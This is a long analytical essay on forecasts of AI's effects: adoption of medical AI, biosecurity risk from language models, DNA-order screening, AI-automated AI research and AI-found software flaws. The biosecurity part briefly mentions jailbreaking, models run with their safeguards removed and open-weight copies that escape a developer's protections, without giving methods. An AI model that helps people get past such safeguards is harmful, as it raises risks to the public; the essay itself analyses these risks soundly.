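Self-driving cars may remain rare for some time, even among new cars. An IEEE survey of people at a conference on intelligent vehicles was published under the headline prediction that mass-produced cars would have no steering wheels or pedals by 2035. S&P forecasts that about 85,000 autonomous cars and other light vehicles will be sold in the United States that year, or 0.5 percent of the market.

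## AI in medicine

In the 2016 survey that produced the 2027 date for self-driving trucks, AI researchers also gave an even chance that by 2053 machines would be able to do a surgeon's whole job better and more cheaply than people (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). Only some of the 352 respondents saw the questions about occupations. Grace and colleagues list 97 responses to the last question in that set, so the surgeon date probably rests on about a hundred people.

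The survey's date for surgery, like its other dates, is an estimate of when AI will be able to do the work, not when it will be used. In the 2022 survey, respondents estimated how many years would pass before "present-day occupations will be fully automatable" (AI Impacts, 2022). Full automation is a high standard for surgery because surgeons also decide whether to operate, explain the risks and deal with complications.

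In 2023 the organizers asked AI researchers which existing job would be among the last that machines could do. Healthcare came third with 56 answers, behind computing and mathematics with 91 and science with 77. The researchers most often named work close to their own. People may see the obstacles best in jobs they know, and this may also be true of doctors who doubt that AI can replace them.

HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023) changed the meaning of the 2022 survey's results by projecting that half of surgeries and surgeon roles may be automated within fifty years. The researchers had estimated the probability that machines could do the whole job, so a 50 percent chance that a machine could replace any surgeon does not mean that machines will replace half of them.

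### What family doctors expected

*Computerization and the future of primary care* (Blease, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018) surveyed British general practitioners (GPs) in June 2018. Of the 1,474 GPs invited, 720 responded. They judged whether future technology would be "able to fully replace and not merely aid human doctors" in six tasks, performing each at least as well as the average GP. Like the surgeon question, this one was about ability. Only GPs who thought replacement likely then estimated when it would become possible. The last column below combines the two answers.

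| Task | Thought replacement likely | Share of all 720 expecting it within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 80% | 64% |
| Prognosis | 53% | 26% |
| Referral to other professionals | 38% | 22% |
| Personal treatment plans | 39% | 22% |
| Diagnosis | 32% | 11% |
| Empathic care | 6% | 2% |

For diagnosis, 68 percent of the doctors thought replacement unlikely at any date, so the median answer is effectively "never". Counting only the 231 doctors who gave a date would produce a median of 11 to 25 years. For documentation, the median of the whole group falls between 2023 and 2028.

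Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes arrived in that period. The Permanente Medical Group, a large California physicians' group, reported that 7,260 of its doctors used such software in about 2.6 million visits between October 2023 and December 2024. It estimated that they saved nearly 15,800 hours, or only about 22 seconds per visit. Doctors still had to check the notes, so the software was aiding them, and the GPs' forecast had not yet come true as worded.

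The GPs' near-unanimous doubt about AI's capacity for empathy now seems less likely to prove right. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Primary Care*, which analyzes the same GPs' written comments, found that many considered communication and empathy exclusively human. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with doctors' answers to 195 medical questions from a public internet forum. Health professionals, without knowing who wrote each answer, rated 45 percent of the chatbot's answers as empathetic, against 5 percent of the doctors'. However, brief replies from forum volunteers are a low standard for comparison, and the study rated only written answers, which are one part of caring for a patient.

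Older GPs gave earlier dates than younger GPs for diagnosis, prognosis and referral. When final-year medical students in Ireland answered the same questions, 37 percent thought technology would probably be able to replace GPs in diagnosis, slightly more than among the GPs. But figures in *Computerization of the Work of General Practitioners* imply that only 8 percent of all the students expected this within ten years.

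### Radiologists and their jobs

Surveys of radiologists have asked more about employment than about when AI capabilities will arrive. In late 2018, Codari, Melazzini and colleagues asked members of the European Society of Radiology what they expected in five to ten years, and reported the results in *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology* (2019). They contacted 24,000 members, and 675 replied. Of those respondents, 32 percent expected AI to increase job opportunities and 23 percent expected it to reduce them. They were almost evenly split on whether it would add to their workload or lighten it. Only 12 percent thought patients would accept reports written by AI alone. These forecasts concern how AI will be used, and the window they cover opened in 2023.

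Other surveys measure worry, which is hard to turn into a forecast. *Knowledge, Attitudes, Perceptions, and Practices Related to Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* surveyed radiologists and trainees in India, and 28 percent chose one of the top two levels of concern when asked about AI taking over radiologists' jobs within ten years. A radiologist might be very concerned about a 10 percent chance of losing a career, so this doesn't mean that 28 percent expected AI to take over those jobs.

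The best-known prediction about radiology came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

Radiologists have since become harder to hire. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American diagnostic radiology training programs had offered a record 1,208 places that year. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. The Codari respondents who expected more jobs were forecasting for Europe, but their prediction had proved right for the United States up to then.

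Employment figures can't show whether a machine reads scans better than a radiologist. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that, it would free 18 percent of their time, which a growing number of scans could easily fill. Hinton's advice also depended on a forecast that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once machines could read images, and that forecast was wrong regardless of how well machines could read them.

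### Drugs discovered with AI

The medical questions in LEAP's second wave were about drug sales and research papers, with nothing on diagnosis, scans or surgery. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. They forecast what share of sales of recently approved American drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI, which is a question about use:

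| Group | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | similar to experts | similar to experts | 45% |
| Public | similar to experts | similar to experts | 15% |

The superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts about 2040, which is unusual for them. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of these sales in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10 percent.

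The 2030 forecast looks high given the figures that Murphy and colleagues showed the panel. A drug counts as "AI-discovered" only if it comes from work that would probably not have happened without AI methods developed after 2022. Successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the start of human trials to approval. At that pace, a drug that entered trials in early 2024 would reach the market in mid-2034. For AI-discovered drugs to make up 5 percent of sales in 2030, a few would therefore have to move unusually fast, or judges would have to interpret "AI-discovered" generously.

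AI has so far seemed to help most in the first phase of trials. In the figures shown to the panel, 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed phase I, which mainly tests safety, compared with roughly 40 to 65 percent historically. About 40 percent passed phase II, no better than usual. If those that passed go on to pass phase III at the historical rate of 58 percent, about one in five molecules that enter trials will pass all three phases, compared with 9 to 15 percent if only the phase I rate were at its historical level. Higher pass rates do not shorten the years that patients must be observed.

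An approved drug does not reach everyone who needs it. In the tenth wave, the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that many panelists doubted AI-discovered treatments would matter much in the near term, because weak health systems and poverty keep these deaths high.

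### From authorization to use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices, including software, and publishes a list of those that use AI. In Metaculus' *When will the US FDA authorize 1,000 AI/ML-enabled medical devices?* (2023), 18 forecasters estimated June 29, 2025. The list had passed 1,000 devices by the end of 2024 and reached nearly 1,250 in July 2025. About three quarters of the devices were for radiology. On the same site, 24 forecasters did not expect AI to prescribe most American medication independently until 2050.

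Authorization makes a device available, and how widely hospitals then use such devices depends a great deal on the measure:

- In the US government's hospital data, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI built into their records systems in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier. A hospital with a single such tool counts.
- When researchers repeated the European radiologists' survey in 2024, 48 percent of the 572 respondents used AI, up from 20 percent in 2018. Only about 2 percent of those invited replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to.
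- Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 11 billion American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for AI procedures that had their own billing codes. Only two kinds had more than 10,000 claims, one for heart disease and one for diabetic eye disease.

The claims data understate use because they miss tools that hospitals pay for themselves. Still, the eye-disease tools had only about 15,000 claims in total, although the first was authorized in 2018 and tens of millions of people in the country have diabetes and should have their eyes checked regularly. It is possible that in 2023 most hospitals used AI but hardly any patients had received an AI diagnosis.

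### A trial of breast screening

The strongest evidence for an AI tool in screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University. Between April 2021 and December 2022, her team randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists in this group could also see the areas the system had marked as suspicious.

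| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. Finding more is not always a benefit, since some small cancers would never have caused harm. The main measure was therefore the one in the last row, cancers that appeared within two years of a clear result. The trial was designed to show that this rate was at most 20 percent higher with AI than without it. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a margin of error from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore showed that reading with AI was not meaningfully worse by this measure, but did not prove that it was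 better.

The final result appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first women enrolled. Much of that time was unavoidable, because counting missed cancers required two years of follow-up. The software kept changing during the study, so the evidence is about a version that hospitals might no longer choose.

Some screening programmes adopted AI before the Swedish trial had produced results. The region around Copenhagen began using it in routine screening in November 2021, while the trial was still recruiting, and by then twelve German screening sites were offering it to their radiologists. Britain was more cautious. In February 2025, after the first Swedish results had been published, its government announced another trial, of nearly 700,000 women. A panel asked in 2020 when AI would be in regular use for reading mammograms could have answered 2021 and been right about Denmark,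 or answered 2025 and still been too early for Britain.

### What takes the time

Few AI tools have evidence as good as that for the tool tested in the MASAI trial. The FDA clears most AI devices because they are similar to something already on the market, usually without a new randomized trial. This process gets devices on sale quickly but leaves each hospital to decide whether they would help its own patients.

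A tool that worked where its developers tested it may do badly elsewhere. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis. It raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was right. Hospitals can catch such failures by testing a tool on their own records, but in 2023 only 61 percent of American hospitals with predictive models had tested theirs for accuracy this way.

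A hospital that wants an AI tool must still make it work with its scanners, records and security rules. In 2023 England's health service set out to introduce AI for chest scans in 66 hospital trusts. Researchers led by a team at University College London found that contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. In June 2025, a year and a half after the contracts should have been signed, 23 trusts were still not using the tools on patients. The products already existed and the government had provided money, so the delay is a fairly clean measure of deployment lag.

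Getting paid for medical AI is harder where insurers pay for each procedure. The AI test for diabetic eye disease got its own US billing code only in 2021, about three years after it was authorized. A hospital paid per scan gains little from software that prevents unnecessary scans.

Liability can discourage doctors from using even an accurate tool. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) showed members of the public a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56 percent sided with the patient, compared with 73 percent when AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. Radiologists must often overrule a tool that raises many false alarms, and each time they risk dismissing a correct warning.

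Some rules for AI in surgery have yet to be written. *AI surgical robots are coming, but regulation isn’t ready* (epocrates, 2026) summarizes a 2026 review of AI-powered surgical robots by surgeons and researchers at King's College London, who think technical capability is outpacing governance. They expect surgeons to remain the main decision-makers. That would be compatible with the 2053 forecast, which did not require hospitals to let machines take over.

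### Why dangerous errors slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that these delays are typical of any field where mistakes can be fatal. They distinguish progress in AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption, which happens only as fast as people and institutions change. A better model directly speeds up only the progress in methods.

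Narayanan and Kapoor argue that users in safety-critical work need to know when a system fails, not just how well it does on average, and that some failures appear only in real use. The sepsis program is one of their examples. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so it could "predict" sepsis that a doctor had already begun to treat. In tests on old records, these cases looked like successful predictions. Organizations therefore have to start with limited uses, watch what goes wrong, and extend the system gradually. Regulation and lawsuits add to the delay, but Narayanan and Kapoor think caution alone would slow adoption.

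Medicine offers good evidence for this view. Doctors adopted note-taking software within months because they can correct a bad note before signing it, while screening programs spent years checking whether AI missed cancers. But the evidence doesn't show that all the delay is useful. Research on patient safety did not cause the delay in England's contracts, for example. Waiting also has a downside when a tool works. At the rates in the Swedish trial, screening a million women without AI would detect about 1,400 fewer cancers than screening them with it.

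The argument also assumes that adoption depends on institutions that can slow it down. But a doctor can ask a chatbot for a diagnosis on a phone without the approval, contract and budget that a hospital needs to install a diagnostic system.

### Chatbots that doctors and patients already use

In early 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT's launch, Charlotte Blease and other researchers surveyed 1,006 British GPs. A fifth used chatbots or similar tools in their clinical work. Of these users, 28 percent, or about one in eighteen of all the GPs surveyed, used the tools to suggest possible diagnoses. In a survey of Indian radiologists and trainees, 44 percent of those who had heard of generative AI had used ChatGPT, though not necessarily for work.

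Patients took to chatbots at least as quickly. In a 2024 poll by the health research group KFF, about one in six American adults used chatbots for health information at least once a month. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people asked ChatGPT about health every day. That is the company's own count, and asking about a sore throat is very different from deciding on surgery. OpenAI also describes a patient with a rare cancer who used ChatGPT to look for experimental treatments, and families who used it to seek help with rare diseases. The company presents these as success stories, so they are unlikely to include people whom a chatbot misled.

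General chatbots mostly avoid the checks because US device rules depend largely on a product's intended use. A general assistant that answers questions about strokes usually isn't a medical device, although a program sold to detect them is. Millions of people began using general chatbots without anyone first having to run a trial or create a billing code.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a chatbot only gives advice and a person still makes the decision. That is a reasonable answer for a doctor who can recognize a bad suggestion, but a much weaker one for a patient who follows a chatbot's advice not to go to the hospital.

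In a randomized study published in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used a chatbot, and others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases when given the descriptions directly. People who consulted the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than the other group. Users often left out important details or did not pick the right suggestion from several. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details.

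Forecasters had little chance to predict that patients would ask a chatbot instead of calling a doctor, the medical use of AI that spread fastest, because the surveys didn't ask about it. They asked for the dates of other events, namely a machine that could replace a surgeon or a GP, a report written by AI alone, and a certain share of drug sales.

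## Dangerous capabilities and the protections against them

A medical AI tool does good roughly in proportion to the number of patients it reaches, so the date that matters most is when hospitals use it widely. But if an AI system could help someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid, a single capable user might be enough to cause harm, so the date to worry about is when the capability becomes available. If the likely culprit is a government or someone inside the laboratory that builds the system, that date could even be when the capability becomes feasible. Protections, by contrast, usually do little until nearly everyone uses them.

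A protection that reaches one person in ten leaves the other nine exposed, but a dangerous capability that spreads only that far may still reach someone who wants to misuse it. Suppose 20 people in the world want to cause a particular harm and lack only the skill, and one person in ten uses an AI system that supplies it. If the 20 are no more likely than anyone else to use the system, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. If only one person in a hundred uses it, the chance is still 18 percent. People with a strong motive would probably seek the system out, which would raise these chances.

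Predicting that a dangerous capability will arrive later than it does is usually a worse mistake than predicting that it will arrive earlier. With protections, predicting too early is usually worse, because people may rely on protections that don't exist yet.

### What biosecurity experts expected

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published what was then the largest study of expert views on how AI language models might help people use biological weapons. The institute's summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes a panel of 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated it for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026, and for scenarios with safeguards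 in place.

In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what to do when virology experiments go wrong.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
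| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

If the risk stayed the same for ten years, 0.3 percent a year would add up to about 3 percent and 1.5 percent a year to about 14 percent.

Oddly, the experts gave a slightly higher risk if an AI scored well on a test than if half of non-experts could actually make a virus. They may have thought that an AI as good as the best virologists would also help people who already had some training. With only 46 answers, the difference could also be due to chance.

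Most participants did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. They were off by at least five years, an error similar to the one LEAP's panel made later that year about programming problems. By the experts' own estimates, the risk for 2028 was now 1.5 percent rather than 0.3 percent.

A forum post, *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, argues that the panel may not represent the field. The institute invited about 1,500 experts, told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and got 46 completed surveys, a completion rate of 3 percent. Experts willing to spend that long on the survey are probably more worried about the subject than their colleagues, though they may also know more about it.

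Events in 2028 will not show whether the panel's risk estimates were right. If the year passes without such an epidemic, forecasts of 0.3 and 1.5 percent will both get nearly perfect Brier scores, although the second is five times the first.

### What a test score shows about real risk

The reason to take the virology test seriously is that it covers practical work. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped write its 322 questions, based many of them on problems from their own experiments, and made the questions hard to answer with a web search. The article presents the score as a reasonable proxy for skill that is useful for good or bad purposes.

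An attacker needs more than knowledge, as *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out. That paper reviews earlier studies of whether chatbots help people plan an attack. The first was alarming but did not check what people could find without a chatbot. Later studies compared chatbot users with people who had only the internet, and none found a significant increase in risk. Those studies used older models. Even with a written plan, an attacker would still have much to do to produce a working weapon.

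A trial in a real laboratory provides better evidence. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts:

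| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, as did four of the 77 with it. These numbers are too small to rule out that AI helped somewhat. But they are strong evidence against the median forecast, because a true success rate of 27 percent would have produced about 21 successes with AI.

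The virologists knew the work best and made the least accurate forecasts. This fits Tichy's view that specialists underestimate how hard it is to make something work in practice. But there were only 17 virologists, so the size of their error is uncertain.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. (An outbreak could also count as large if it caused $1 trillion in damage.) Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

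The starting figure of 0.3 percent is perhaps more revealing than the small drop. The second panel first answered after o3 had matched the virologists, a result that had been expected to raise the risk to 1.5 percent. Yet its median was the same as the one the earlier experts gave without assuming anything about AI. The earlier median covered only experts, while superforecasters made up about two fifths of the second panel, and some of its members may not have known about o3's score. But the comparison suggests that people expect a test result to raise their estimates of risk more than it does.

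The trial tested beginners, so it doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who may be the greater danger. It also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more. The forecasters expected success with AI to rise only to 7 percent if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and to 11 percent in 2030. They may have overcorrected after guessing far too high for the first trial. If a future trial found that 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, their median risk estimate would rise to 0.7 percent.

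Experts thus predicted too late a date for the test score and too early a date for the practical help. This comes close to comparing what AI can do with what difference it makes, which the 2022 tournament did not do. It is not evidence about deployment, because everyone in the AI group had the tools from the first day.

### How far the safeguards are in force

The experts' encouraging figure of 0.4 percent depended on more conditions than the table suggests. They assumed that major economies would legally require companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. They also assumed that AI companies would guard against *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, and that the most advanced models would be proprietary. The developer of a proprietary model does not release its weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior. The short version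 of the institute's findings omits the condition about proprietary models, which is probably the hardest to meet.

The world does not meet this condition in late 2026. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed ones on general benchmarks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that anyone can adapt such a model and use it privately, outside any regulation. The safeguards a company puts on its own service don't apply to copies on other people's computers.

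Screening of DNA orders has advanced further. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy, described in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. The policy requires anyone with federal funding for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check customers and orders and report suspicious ones. It also covers machines that make DNA in a buyer's own laboratory. Violators can lose their funding for up to five years.

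The policy takes full effect in October 2027, two and a half years after o3 matched the virologists. Even then it won't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that sells only to them will have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress could extend the rules to everyone, but neither has passed.

Other governments have made no more progress. The UK government published screening guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary. Ministers were still considering a law in August 2026, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* found that practices in the EU were uneven and compared three remedies: voluntary guidance, conditions on research funding, and mandatory rules. The experts' forecast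 assumed mandatory rules, but Britain has voluntary guidance and the United States has now chosen conditions on research funding.

Hopkins (2026) recounts in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that companies were screening orders voluntarily before governments took an interest, so this delay was not caused by waiting for an invention. There is also little expert opposition. In June 2026, scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a letter reported in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and NTI says that major American DNA companies support a law covering the whole market. The White House policy still came 15 months after its deadline. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American buyers.

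If only some DNA suppliers screen their orders, the benefit may be much less than proportional, since an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that backs work on DNA screening. It wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous orders in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to suppliers that screen, then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent of all suppliers, would catch a dangerous order. Partly because the rest would miss it, Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers from knowing which suppliers are lax, and to pass warning signs to the police.

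Those goals are for two years after the year the experts were forecasting, and the protection may weaken in the meantime. Monrad and colleagues say advances in biotechnology and AI agents have already made some current screening inadequate on its own. They are working on improvements but would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being effective. Their admission is credible because they have spent years promoting screening.

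### AI that does AI research

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists in LEAP's ninth wave agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. If AI advanced three times as fast as now, a safeguard that took two and a half years to introduce would have to handle seven and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace.

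One possible cause of such a speed-up is AI that does AI research. A company can use it in its own laboratory without releasing anything, so it could start to matter almost as soon as it becomes feasible.

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The survey measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better algorithms halve the power needed for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants forecast whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace.

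The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' 8 percent. When both groups then assumed that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent and the experts' to 20.5 percent. METR concludes that seeing AI do this would settle most of the disagreement. With eight experts, though, the median is the midpoint between the fourth- and fifth-highest answers, so it can stay the same even if several experts change their answers. METR calls the results only suggestive.

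The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. The survey covered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. For each event, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when forecasters assumed a tenfold acceleration. Many experts took rapid acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, whereas superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to slow its effects.

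The last two-year period that could meet the question's criteria begins in January 2027, so evidence from late 2026 is directly relevant. If progress in 2027 were 1.5 times the earlier pace, progress in 2028 would have to be 4.5 times the earlier pace to fit six years' growth into two.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success in October ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

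Doubling the success rate on such tasks does not double the speed of research. Suppose AI could do 46 percent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace. Research would be about 1.9 times as fast (1 / 0.54). To triple the speed, AI would have to do two thirds of the work. Even 1.9 is too high, because the 46 percent covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, people have to deal with the failures, and experiments still need computing time.

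Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

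Both companies' reports could be accurate. AI can take over many short tasks, and most of the typing, while people's decisions and the supply of computing power still determine how fast the work goes. AI was already widely deployed at Google DeepMind, measured by share of code, but the effect the METR survey asked about had not appeared.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, soon gave a different account in an interview published on November 29. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He may have had newer results in mind, or he may have meant that releases were coming faster, not that ability was growing faster. Company leaders also have reasons to make progress sound exciting, or orderly when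 their company faces regulation. The October report deserves more weight for now because it included measurements, but it came from the same company, and another reading of its index could change this assessment.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even if it succeeds on time, only nine months of the survey's period will remain.

### Software flaws found and fixed

LEAP's forecasters mentioned cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure most often as sources of serious harm, ahead of deliberate human weaponization of AI. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They gave an even chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035, which implies about a 31 percent chance of one by that date. They expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI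 to grow from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid.

An AI system that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to report the flaw, wait for the software's maintainers to write a fix, and get users to install it.

By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, but if that share holds while the total doubles, the number they exploit will also double.

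A rich company can keep up with at least some of this. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). AI can also help prevent flaws, as Claude's machine-checked proofs for open-source libraries show.

Fixes elsewhere are coming much more slowly. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 listed as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4 percent of the total had a recorded fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). The true share is probably higher, because some of the reports may have been recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger. But a fix protects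 only people who install it, and the ledger's count of fixes does not show how many have.
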